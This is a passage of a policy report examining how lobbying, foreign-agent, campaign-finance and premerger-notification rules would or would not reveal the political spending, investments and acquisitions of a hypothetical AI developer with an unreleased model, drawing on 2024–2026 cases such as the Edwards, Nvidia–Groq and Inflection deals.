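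A company can also avoid being named by lobbying through a trade association. The association's registration has to name a member as an affiliate only if the member pays more than $5,000 a quarter towards the association's lobbying and takes an active part in directing it. In one of the guidance's examples, each member pays $30,000 a month towards the association's costs, including lobbying. The association doesn't have to name a member that sends a representative to the annual meeting and informally passes on its list of priorities.

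### Demonstrating the model to officials

Demonstrating the system to officials might be the company's most persuasive form of lobbying. Whether a demonstration counts as a lobbying contact depends first on who attends. A session for career scientists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology normally wouldn't count, because it would involve no covered officials. A session for a senator would count if it was meant to influence an AI bill, unless an exception applied.

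The text of the Act, in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, contains 19 exceptions. Four of them could plausibly apply to a demonstration:

- **Written answers.** A company may answer an official's request for specific information in writing. A test report could qualify, but a live demonstration couldn't.
- **Required communications.** These include anything that a subpoena, a law or a federal contract requires. A defence contractor could demonstrate a system it had agreed to supply, but the guidance says this exception doesn't cover attempts to influence policy or win another contract.
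- **Responses to public notices.** An agency may publish a notice inviting comments. The response must go to the official named in the notice, so a private session for a senator wouldn't qualify.
- **Legally protected information.** This exception applies if the company couldn't report the communication without revealing something that the law forbids it to disclose. A classified demonstration might qualify. A commercial secret probably wouldn't, because the company is usually free to disclose its own secrets.

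Even the last exception may be narrower than it looks, because a report only has to describe the issue and name the agency. A company could often report a classified meeting without revealing anything classified.

A private demonstration meant to change a senator's vote would therefore probably be a lobbying contact. But a single contact doesn't make anyone a lobbyist, and a chief executive who gave several demonstrations would probably still spend less than 20% of her time on lobbying. If the company was already registered, it would have to include her travel and a share of her salary in its reported lobbying expenses, but it wouldn't have to name her. The public might see only that the company had lobbied the Senate about AI. The senator would know about the system and could warn others or call a hearing, but the Lobbying Disclosure Act wouldn't require either.

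### Foreign agents

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires more detail than the Lobbying Disclosure Act, but only from people who act for foreign interests. An agent must register with the Justice Department within ten days of becoming one and file a public report every six months. These reports include the agent's contacts with officials, which the quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act leave out.

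The law covers agents of a "foreign principal", which can be a foreign government, a political party, a company based abroad or most individuals living abroad. Someone becomes an agent by meeting two tests:

1. They act at the order or request of the foreign principal, or under its direction or control. Acting for an intermediary that the foreign principal largely controls or finances can also count.
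2. They do certain things in the United States for the foreign principal, such as trying to influence policy, running a publicity campaign or representing it before federal officials.

A federal appeals court held in 1982 that a "request" in the Foreign Agents Registration Act means something between a command and a plea, so a general appeal from abroad for support doesn't make everyone who responds an agent.

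Two exemptions from foreign-agent registration matter most for companies. The first covers private, nonpolitical business. It also covers some political activity that serves a foreign company's ordinary business interests, as long as a foreign government doesn't direct the activity and it doesn't directly promote that government's political interests. The second covers people who lobby for a foreign company and register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, unless a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary.

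The Justice Department has become less willing to prosecute FARA violations. On 5 February 2025, her first day as Attorney General, Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges only for conduct similar to traditional espionage by foreign governments. She told the department's FARA staff to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance. But a federal appeals court in Washington limited civil enforcement in 2024, when it held in a case against the casino owner Steve Wynn that the department couldn't force someone to register after the relationship with the foreign principal had ended. An agent who stops before the department goes to court may therefore never have to disclose anything.

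In January 2025, the department proposed a rule that would have narrowed the commercial exemption. The rule would have excluded activity that a foreign government influenced or mainly benefited from, and applied a broader test to other activity, based on all the circumstances. The comment period closed that March, and the department does not appear to have adopted a final rule.

### A sovereign fund as an investor

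Foreign states already invest in leading AI developers. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic. A sovereign fund is a foreign principal, but buying shares in a developer doesn't make the developer the fund's agent. The developer would have to engage in political activity in the United States for the fund, at its request or under its direction.

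If a foreign fund buys 3% of the example company and doesn't try to influence it, the company doesn't have to register under FARA and normally doesn't have to name the fund in its lobbying registration. If the fund bought 25%, a registered company would have to name it, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires registrants to name foreign owners of at least 20% of the client. The company still wouldn't become the fund's agent by lobbying for its own benefit.

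The answer would probably change if the fund asked the company to press Congress to allow more exports of AI chips to the fund's home country. That would be political activity at a foreign government's request, and neither exemption would likely apply. But the company might also want to sell its services there, and could then say it was lobbying for itself. To prove otherwise, the Justice Department would need evidence of the fund's request, which would probably be in private messages.

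FARA also wouldn't require the company to report giving the fund access to its unreleased system, because sharing technology with an investor isn't in itself political activity in the United States. The company could therefore give a foreign government the benefit of its lead without filing anything under FARA, though export controls might restrict sharing the system.

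## Campaign-finance reports

The example company's $50 million in political donations could be easier to trace than its lobbying. Its name could be public within seven weeks if it gives the money to a group that has to report its donors, but may never appear if it gives to a nonprofit.

### What a company may fund

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers federal campaign-finance law, which bars companies from giving money or services to candidates for Congress or the presidency. According to an FEC guide, a company can set up a political committee that gives to candidates, but it can't use its general funds for the gifts. The committee's money comes mainly from executives and shareholders, in limited amounts.

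A company may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate the spending with candidates or their campaigns. eCFR's *Corporations and labor organizations making independent expenditures and electioneering communications* lets it buy advertisements for or against a candidate on this condition. It may also fund a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums but can't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. FEC's *AO 2010-11* (2010), an advisory opinion, allows companies to give these committees unlimited amounts.

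Federal contractors are an exception and may not fund super PACs. If the example company sold software to the Pentagon, it could not contribute, but its founders could still give their own money.

The company could also give to a social-welfare nonprofit, often called a 501(c)(4) after the relevant part of the tax code. These groups can take unlimited corporate money and spend some of it on elections, as long as electioneering isn't their main activity. They don't normally have to name their donors.

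### When a January 2027 gift would become public

Super PACs name their donors in regular reports, which they can file less often in non-election years such as 2027. According to the FEC's *2025 Semi-annual reports (PACs and parties)*, committees that file quarterly in election years switch automatically to half-yearly reports in other years. Other committees file monthly. The FEC's *Year-End Report notice for PACs and parties (2026)* gives the 2027 deadlines for both schedules.

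Faster reports cover independent expenditures, meaning spending on messages that openly support or oppose a candidate. FEC's *Independent expenditures* explains that a committee must report within 48 hours once it has spent $10,000 on a race. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. A company that buys the advertisements itself has the same 48-hour deadline, which also applies in non-election years. But a super PAC does not name its donors in these reports.

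Suppose the company spends the money on 4 January 2027, the day it starts trading. The first public trace depends on the route.

| Route | First public trace | Latest date | Name in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own advertisement about a candidate | 48-hour report | 6 January 2027 | The company |
| Gift to a super PAC that files monthly | February report | 20 February 2027 | The company |
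| Gift to a super PAC that files half-yearly | Mid-year report | 31 July 2027 | The company |
| Gift to a nonprofit that funds a super PAC the same month | The super PAC's report | 20 February or 31 July 2027 | The nonprofit |
| Gift to a nonprofit that campaigns on issues | The nonprofit's tax return | 15 May 2028, or November with an extension | The nonprofit |

Disclosure takes 47 days if a super PAC files monthly, only five days longer than Anthropic used Mythos before publishing its system card. It takes 208 days if the super PAC files half-yearly, longer than OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house. The company can choose the slower schedule by choosing which super PAC to fund.

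The tax return would show the nonprofit's total income, and any large grants it made, but the public version leaves out donors' names.

### Nonprofits and new companies between donor and committee

A donor may not give in someone else's name. If the example company put $50 million into a new firm called Lakeview Inc. and told it to pass the money to a super PAC, the company would probably be breaking the law by using Lakeview as a "straw donor". But the super PAC would report the gift as coming from Lakeview, and the report would look the same if Lakeview were an obscure firm legally giving its own earnings.

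Giving through a nonprofit is safer for the donor. If the company supports a nonprofit's general work, and the nonprofit decides for itself to fund a super PAC, the company hasn't made the gift to the super PAC. It would be a straw-donor case only if the company had directed the money there, and proof of that would probably be in private messages.

Donors used both routes in 2026. The blog post *Anti-Gallrein Super PAC Completely Funded By Mystery LLC* (jaeger, 2026) describes a committee that spent nearly $6.7 million against a Kentucky congressional candidate. Its only reported donor was Tamarack Aspen Inc., a firm registered in Delaware three days before the committee registered with the FEC. The filings don't link any individual to the firm. On the Democratic side, *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that a group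 of super PACs named only a weeks-old nonprofit as the source of at least $26 million.

Watchdog groups look for this pattern, in which a new entity makes a very large gift. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, filed a complaint over more than $2.5 million that six committees received from a company registered in 2023. CREW, another watchdog, makes a similar allegation about millions of dollars in the 2026 Alaska Senate race in *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC’s apparent straw donor scheme*. Outsiders often can't get beyond an allegation, because they can see that an entity is new but not who funded it.

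The civil penalty for a knowing and wilful violation of the ban on straw donations starts at three times the gift, which would be $150 million for the example company. Settlements can be much smaller. In 2017 several groups agreed to pay $350,000 over a $1.7 million gift made to a super PAC five years earlier, or about a fifth of the gift. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. In 2021 a jury convicted the businessman Lev Parnas of crimes that included disguising the source of $325,000 given to a super PAC in the name of a new energy company.

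### Enforcement without a quorum

The FEC currently can't punish anyone. It needs the votes of four commissioners to open an investigation, approve a fine or issue an advisory opinion, and only two of its six seats are filled. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reports that it has done none of these things since May 2025. In its last year with enough commissioners, it resolved 180 cases with penalties totaling about $1 million, which is 2% of the example company's planned donations.

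Over the following year, the backlog grew from 154 cases to 307. UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, relaying press reports, says that 95 cases are approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties in court. For a gift made in January 2027, that limit would fall in January 2032.

The FEC may soon have a quorum again. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees on 1 December 2026 and that the full Senate will probably confirm them. The FEC would then have exactly four commissioners, two from each party. Since enforcement takes four votes, any one commissioner could block a case.

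Staff still collect and publish the reports, so disclosure continues for donors who obey the law. The risk of getting caught has fallen for those who don't. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now runs Campaign Legal Center, told CBS News that the standstill had led to "more boundary-pushing than we would otherwise see". His organisation has an interest in saying so, but two years without fines very likely had some effect.

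### What the 2026 filings show about AI money

Two rival networks spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation of AI, and Public First wants stricter rules.

In a complaint to the FEC, Campaign Legal Center (2026) listed Leading the Future's main donors as of late April. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had given $50 million, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had given $25 million each. OpenAI isn't on the list, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each. The AI search company Perplexity had given $100,000.

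The filings also made it possible to check the network's own claims. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The difference may have been pledges, or money for parts of the network that report separately or not at all.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections. The nonprofit didn't have to name Anthropic as a donor, but the public knows about the gift because Anthropic announced it.

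NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The filings available before the election showed lower totals. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC's count up to 20 October, gives about $34 million in independent expenditures for Leading the Future and $39 million for the groups that favour safeguards. Some of the difference comes from later spending and from spending on state races, including more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Florida's next governor.

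The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost it 39% to 35%. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent $8.3 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy, a committee backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him. Those sums total roughly $23 million, while Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives a larger figure, $27.38 million, which covers Leading the Future's spending on all its primaries.

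Meta instead announced groups in 2025 that would put tens of millions of dollars into state politics. Groups that back only state candidates generally don't report to the FEC, so a developer mainly worried about state AI laws could spend heavily without appearing in FEC records.

Campaign-finance reports are good at naming large donors who give openly, but much worse at identifying a company with an unreleased lead. Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic gave money in an election cycle when their companies were using unreleased models, but the fight over regulation is enough to explain those gifts. A $50 million gift from the example company would make news, but Andreessen Horowitz gave the same amount and doesn't develop frontier models.

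The filings also show little about what the money bought. Leading the Future's main committee bought no election advertisements itself, but sent $10 million each to Think Big and a Republican arm, American Mission. According to Campaign Legal Center, 96.8% of Think Big's spending went to one new firm and 94.4% of American Mission's went to another. Both firms were formed on the same day and used mail centres in Nevada as addresses. The complaint alleges that they exist to hide the real suppliers, and the FEC can't rule on it without a quorum. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, reports that the network later routed more than $30 million in total through new Delaware corporations. If a super PAC bought AI services through a firm like these, its reports wouldn't name the developer.

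### What voters could see before polling day

By the time New Yorkers voted in June, they could have used two sets of public filings to trace Think Big's advertisements to Leading the Future, and from there to Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans.

Super PACs did not have to name people who donated in the nearly three weeks before the general election on 3 November until after the vote. According to the FEC, the last report before the election was due on 22 October and covered the period up to 14 October. The next was due on 3 December, so a donor who gave to a super PAC on 15 October could stay unnamed until a month after the vote. In those weeks the super PAC had to report its spending within 24 hours, so voters could see that it was buying advertisements but not whose new donations were paying for them.

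Some groups plan around these dates. IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* (2026) describes Lead Left PAC, which registered on 24 April 2026 and backed weak candidates in Democratic primaries. The PAC's 20 June filing, made after some of those primaries, showed $3 million from a Republican committee. That committee's money came from a nonprofit that didn't have to name its donors, so even this late filing didn't reveal the original source. The Kentucky committee filed its report weeks after the vote, though it was due 12 days before.

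For a gift made in January 2027, even the half-yearly report would give voters more than a year's notice before the next general election for Congress, in November 2028. But the report would arrive after the company had used its system for almost seven months.

### Giving a campaign access to the model

The company might help a candidate more by lending its system than by giving money. The system could test thousands of messages on simulated voters, or write a different advertisement for every street. Campaign-finance law counts a free service as a contribution worth its "usual and normal charge", and a discount as a contribution worth the difference. Companies may not contribute to federal candidates, so even a small gift of this kind is illegal.

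An unreleased model has no usual charge, because nobody outside the company can buy it. In an invented example, a Senate campaign uses the model for a month, and the computing costs the company $5,000. The same usage of the best model on sale would cost $20,000, and human consultants would charge $2 million for work of equal quality. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, and the company could defend either.

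If the campaign pays nothing, the gift is illegal at any of these prices. But the campaign could pay $20,000 and claim that this was the market rate. Its report would then show a small payment for software, as many other campaigns' reports do, even if the service was worth a hundred times as much.

The FEC has dealt with free and discounted technology before, in three advisory opinions that point to a way of handling this.

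- In 1996 it told the online service CompuServe that it couldn't give free accounts to federal candidates, even though it planned to offer them to all candidates.
- In 2018 it let Microsoft give campaigns extra account security at no additional charge. Microsoft would offer the service regardless of party and had a business reason, since a hacked campaign could damage its reputation.
- In 2019 it let the security firm Area 1 charge campaigns a low price, because the firm offered the same price to comparable customers outside politics.

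Private access for one favoured candidate would be hard to justify under any of these standards. The company wouldn't be offering the system to the candidate's opponents, it has no outside customers whose price it could match, and a plan to shape AI law isn't the sort of business reason that Microsoft gave. On this reasoning, the campaign's $20,000 wouldn't make the deal lawful, since the company would be selling the candidate something it refused to sell to anyone else. This is an inference, because none of the three opinions concerned a product that wasn't on sale. The FEC can't issue a new opinion until it has a quorum.

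The FEC could also write a formula for valuing an unreleased model, as it has for opinion polls, which lose value as they age. A campaign that accepts a poll more than 15 days after the first recipient got it counts half of the poll's original value. That falls to 5% after 60 days and to nothing after 180. The formula for a model could use the price the developer charges when the model later goes on sale. This would be harder to apply than the poll rule, which starts from a known cost, because a developer might never sell its best model.

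A super PAC could lawfully accept free access to an unreleased model, because it can take unlimited gifts from companies. It would have to report the gift's dollar value and the company's name. An entry for "software services" donated by a private AI developer would be one of the more useful clues in any of these filings, but readers couldn't tell from it which model the super PAC had used. The company could avoid such an entry by running the model itself and paying for its own advertisements. The filings would then show only the ordinary report of what the advertisements cost.

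Employees may be able to use an unreleased model lawfully to help candidates directly. People can volunteer for a campaign without making a contribution, and FEC rules let them make occasional use of their employer's facilities, with a safe harbour of one hour a week or four hours a month. They have to reimburse the employer only for any increase in its running costs. The FEC wrote that rule with equipment such as telephones and office computers in mind, and it's unclear whether it would cover such a model. If it did, an engineer could spend an hour a week using the model to plan a candidate's campaign and repay the company for the computing, and nothing in the public record would point to it.

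## Premerger notification and deals built to fall outside it

The example company could also use its lead to take control of other firms. In the United States, large acquisitions require premerger notification, a confidential filing that both sides make under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act before the deal closes. This filing gives officials time to intervene, whereas they usually learn of trades, lobbying and donations only afterwards, if at all. But the company could probably complete both of its planned deals without filing.

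### How a purchase goes through the HSR process

Suppose that on 4 January 2027 the company agrees to buy a medical-software firm for $300 million. Whether it has to file a premerger notification depends on the size of the deal and of the two firms.

A deal is large enough for premerger notification if it leaves the buyer holding more than $133.9 million of the other firm's shares or assets, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026). The total includes anything the buyer already held, so buying a firm in instalments doesn't avoid the test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger enforcement with the Justice Department, adjusts the threshold every year. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the threshold in force on the closing date applies.

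The size of the firms matters only for deals worth up to $535.5 million. In that range, the parties generally have to file only if one has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million (Hughes Hubbard, 2026). If the target isn't a manufacturer, usually only its assets count. The example company is easily big enough, so the two must file if the software firm has $40 million of assets but not if it has $20 million, even though the price is more than twice the $133.9 million threshold. Some young AI firms could fall below the asset minimum because their staff and home-grown code mostly don't appear on their balance sheets, though a firm that had just raised a lot of cash wouldn't.

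Once both firms have filed and the buyer has paid a fee of between $35,000 and $2.46 million, they normally have to wait 30 days before closing. During that time, according to the Federal Register's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2023), FTC staff check that the filing is complete, and staff at both agencies look for competition problems and recommend whether to investigate. If the company filed on 11 January and nobody objected, it could close the deal after 10 February.

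An agency that wants to investigate further issues a "second request" for documents and data. Complying usually takes months. Once the parties have substantially complied, the agency has 30 days to decide whether to go to court, according to Mondaq.

Firms notified about 2,000 deals in the year to September 2025, according to Mondaq's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity And Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*. The agencies opened an initial investigation into 9.7% of them and issued second requests for 41 (2.1%). Only four of those 41 deals were worth $300 million or less, so the software purchase would probably go through without a second request.

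### What officials can learn that the public can't

The HSR Act exempts filings from freedom-of-information requests and bars the agencies from publishing them, except when relevant to a legal proceeding. Congress may see them, but other departments generally can't. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the agencies ask about voluntary waivers that would let them share filers' information with the Department of War.

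The FTC may therefore know about a deal that the public never hears of. The main exception is early termination, in which the agencies agree to end the 30-day wait early and publish a notice naming the firms. They did this 265 times in the last seven months of the 2025 fiscal year. A company that wanted to avoid attention could wait the full 30 days.

The attached documents are likely to be the most revealing part of a filing. A buyer has to submit studies it prepared for its officers or directors that analyse the deal's effect on competition. A board paper might explain that the software firm's data would improve the company's unreleased system, or that the system could soon replace the firm's product. Few other filings would come so close to describing the lead. But executives know that officials may read these papers, and lawyers advise them to write with that in mind, so the company might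 not mention the system in them.

### The expanded form and the court that struck it down

The agencies proposed a much longer HSR form in June 2023, and a narrower version took effect on 10 February 2025. They received more than 3,000 filings on it over the following year.

The old form finds competing firms mainly through industry codes. Each side lists its revenue by code, and an overlap shows up where both have revenue under the same one. A system that the example company uses only internally has no customers and so no sales to list. Several items in the expanded form would have told officials more:

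- Filers had to describe products that competed or could compete with the other firm's, including known planned products. If the company intended to release its system in March 2027, and the system did what the software firm's product does, it would have had to say so in January.
- They had to describe significant supply links, including sales to the other side's competitors. Officials could have seen that the company supplied AI to the software firm's rivals.
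- They had to name more minority holders. The old form already covers many holders of 5% or more, but for a limited partnership it covers only the general partner. The expanded form added limited partners with a say over board seats, which could have shown that an outside investor had influence over the buyer.
- The buyer had to list officers and directors who held similar posts at other companies in the target's industry.
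- Both sides had to explain the reasons for the deal and point to documents that supported them.
- They had to submit more internal documents, including some regular reports on competition that they had given to the chief executive.

The description of planned products would probably have helped most here. But a company that never intended to sell its system could argue that the system wasn't a planned product, and the example company might prefer to keep its system to itself indefinitely.

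On 12 February 2026 Jeremy Kernodle, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the expanded premerger notification form in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. He held that the FTC had exceeded its authority and hadn't shown that the form's benefits reasonably outweighed its costs. According to Greenberg Traurig, the FTC itself estimated that the new form cost three times as much to complete as the old one.

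According to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026), the FTC objected that the judge wanted evidence of an actual harmful merger that the extra information would have prevented. Such evidence is hard to collect because officials learn least about the deals they clear without closer review. But the FTC could have studied some of those deals afterward. In its request for comments, it now asks the public for examples of harmful deals that escaped closer review, which suggests that it still doesn't have many.

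The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, kept the expanded form in force for a month while it considered the FTC's request for a longer stay, then refused the request on 19 March. Filers can now use either the old form or the expanded one. In May the court put the appeal on hold at the FTC's request. Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026) reports that the FTC was considering revisions and aimed to publish any proposed rule by the end of the year. National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* reported in November that the appeal was on hold until 31 December and that companies were still waiting for a proposal.

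Even a rule proposed in December would have to go through public comment before taking effect, so the example company could almost certainly still use the old form in January 2027. The agencies can ask for the missing information during the 30-day wait, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)* points out, but they would need some reason to ask.

### Purchases below the threshold

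A buyer doesn't have to file if the deal is worth $133.9 million or less, but it may not split or disguise a larger deal to get under that figure. An FTC rule requires the agencies to ignore any step the parties took to avoid filing and to look at the substance of the transaction.

The agencies applied this rule to Edwards Lifesciences, a US medical-device maker. In July 2024 Edwards bought JC Medical, which was testing a new heart valve, for $115 million plus milestone payments of about $1.8 million. That was below the threshold at the time, $119.5 million. Edwards also agreed to invest $25 million in the seller, Genesis MedTech. The government alleged that the investment was partly payment for JC Medical, which would bring the price to about $142 million.

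One day later, Edwards agreed to buy JC Medical's only US competitor in clinical trials of this kind of valve. The FTC sued to block the second purchase, and a court granted a preliminary injunction in January 2026. Edwards and Genesis later agreed to pay a total of $12 million for failing to file a premerger notification for the first purchase, but denied breaking the law. The penalty was the largest ever for this offence.

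According to the FTC's complaint, Edwards was worried about delay because it was negotiating both purchases at once. The second deal may well have led officials to the first. A company that made a single small purchase and didn't then try to buy the only rival would have given them much less reason to look.

### Stakes that don't give control

A buyer of voting shares can also skip the filing if it ends up with 10% or less of the company and is buying "solely for the purpose of investment", which means it has no intention of taking part in the company's basic business decisions. The FTC has long regarded competing with the company as inconsistent with this exemption.

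The investment firm ValueAct relied on the exemption when it bought more than $2.5 billion of shares in Halliburton and Baker Hughes, two oil-services companies that were planning to merge. The Justice Department alleged that ValueAct meant to influence the merger and the companies' other decisions, and in 2016 ValueAct agreed to pay $11 million. The agencies are now considering whether to state explicitly that an investor loses the exemption if it uses its shares to influence a company's prices, quality or output.

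This test could matter for the example company's 4.9% holding in a listed firm, which is too small for a public ownership report. The HSR threshold is a dollar amount, not a percentage, so the holding would exceed it if the firm were worth more than about $2.73 billion ($133.9 million / 0.049). If the company only wanted a profit, it could use the investment exemption, and its swaps wouldn't count here either. If it wanted to press the firm to adopt its AI, it would have to file and wait before its holding exceeded the threshold. It would also have to notify the firm, so management would know about a stake that other shareholders couldn't see.

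Buying shares that can't vote for directors doesn't require a filing, whatever the price. Buying shares that can later become voting shares requires one only when they convert, and the agencies complain that by then the deal may already have removed a competitor. For partnerships and limited liability companies, which issue no voting shares in this sense, a buyer must file only if it gains control. Control generally means a right to at least half of the profits, or at least half of the assets if the business closes.

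In June 2025, Meta paid about $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory. Press reports at the time described the stake as non-voting. If they were right, the stake itself needed no premerger filing, despite its price. Meta may still have made one, since the agencies couldn't have announced it.

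An FTC staff report from January 2025 shows how much a partner can get from an AI developer without controlling it. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion in investment. The cloud companies received rights to a share of revenue or profit, and some rights to be consulted or to limit the developers' actions. The developers had to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services. The partners could also access the developers' models and confidential technical and business information unavailable to others.

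FTC staff worried that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, and harder for the two developers to change cloud providers. The finding about confidential access is more important for detecting an unreleased lead, because a partner with that access might know about a better system months before the public does, or even benefit from using it.

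The FTC learned these terms by ordering the companies to answer questions, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It sent the orders in January 2024 and published its report a year later, leaving out commercially sensitive details. That is a long delay, but the report revealed arrangements that an HSR filing might never have covered.

### Licences and hired teams

A company can also pay for what it wants from a firm without buying the firm. The HSR Act treats a patent as an asset, so buying one can require a filing. Acquiring an exclusive licence can too, because it stops everyone else, including the patent's owner, from using the invention commercially. The FTC gave this reasoning in a rule for drug companies in the Federal Register (2013), and said that exclusive licences in other industries could also be reportable. A non-exclusive licence generally isn't an acquisition,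 because the owner can still use the technology and license it to others.

Hiring people isn't an acquisition of assets either, since a firm doesn't own its staff. According to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector*, the licence in a typical licence-and-hire deal is non-exclusive, and the startup keeps the technology but is effectively a shell.

Three of the best-known deals followed this pattern:

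| Deal | Reported terms | What regulators did |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff joined Microsoft. | The FTC reportedly opened an inquiry. The UK reviewed and cleared the deal. |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion, including a non-exclusive licence. Both founders and some researchers joined Google. | The Justice Department reportedly opened an inquiry in 2025. |
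| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion to $20 billion, including a non-exclusive licence. The chief executive and most engineers joined Nvidia. | The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid review. |

Reports differ even on the price of the Groq deal. The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal* gives a higher figure than Kitson (2026) does in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*. The Spokesman-Review also states that Groq didn't file the licence for antitrust review. Outsiders can't look up whether the companies in the other two deals filed, though they can infer from the deals' structure that the companies may not have.

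Nvidia says it didn't acquire Groq and that Groq remains a separate business. Groq does still sell cloud computing, and in August 2026 it announced a $350 million funding round that Nvidia planned to join. But whether the deal removed a competitor depends more on what Groq can still do than on whether it still exists. Nvidia is building Groq's technology into its own computing platform, and a chip company that has lost most of its engineers will find it hard to design competitive chips.

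The Justice Department opened its investigation shortly after the companies announced the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, according to *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq* in The Indian Express. Two people with knowledge of the inquiry said the department might find no wrongdoing, or might fine Nvidia, but probably wouldn't undo the deal.

The fine for failing to file may do little to deter a large company. The maximum is about $53,000 a day, or roughly $19 million for a year, which is about 0.1% of the price Nvidia paid.

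### What the US agencies might change

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was starting to examine licence-and-hire deals to check that they weren't attempts to avoid merger review. He blamed the previous administration's aggressive enforcement for making them popular, according to CNA's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports*. By then, regulators had looked at several such deals but hadn't unwound any.

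Another FTC commissioner, Mark Meador, raised a different concern, that a company might hire a team just to keep it away from rivals. Omar Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called these deals a "red flag".

In their March request for comments, the FTC and the Justice Department described an "uptick" in unreported transactions that in practice eliminate a competitor. They asked whether the HSR rules should cover deals that license a company's technology and hire its staff, some non-exclusive licences, and purchases of convertible securities.

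Writing such a rule would be difficult. Davis Polk (2026) warns that a broad definition could cover many ordinary deals that companies don't have to report today. Software companies constantly grant non-exclusive licences, and engineers often change jobs. A rule could instead cover a licence combined with the hiring of, for example, half of a firm's engineers within six months, but a buyer could avoid it by hiring 45% or waiting until the seventh month. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) reports that Ferguson has said no one-size-fits-all rule can settle when a talent deal becomes reportable, though he may issue guidance.

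Nvidia's main defence is that the law should encourage startups and let inventors and workers pursue their dreams. That is a good argument against banning these deals, since engineers should be free to leave and investors are more willing to fund startups they can profitably exit. It is a weaker argument against requiring the parties to report them, because most deals would still go ahead after a confidential filing, a 30-day wait and some legal fees.

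The agencies can already challenge a deal that nobody had to report, as Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry* points out, but they have to find out about it first. They could read about Nvidia's deal with Groq in the news, but a private company that licensed a small firm's technology and hired its staff might never announce it.

### The UK and EU reached different results on Inflection

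The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal even though the companies have no general duty to notify it. British law covers cases in which two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and part of a firm's activities can count as an enterprise.

The CMA applied this test to Microsoft and Inflection. In September 2024, less than six months after the deal, it found that Microsoft had taken over enough of Inflection's team and know-how, together with the licence, for British merger law to apply. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

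The CMA normally has four months from completion to act on a deal, but the four months don't start until the main facts are public or the CMA has been told them. Keeping a deal secret therefore wouldn't protect the example company from a later review. The CMA still needs a sufficient link to Britain, such as a target with more than £100 million of UK turnover or two firms that together supply at least a quarter of some product there. A deal to buy a small American startup might not meet either test.

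The EU's merger rules require companies to file deals mainly on the basis of turnover, and Inflection had very little. From 2021 the European Commission tried to fill this gap by inviting member states to refer smaller deals to it, even when they had no power to review those deals themselves. It used this method against Illumina, a US gene-sequencing company, over its purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail. On 3 September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission couldn't accept such referrals.

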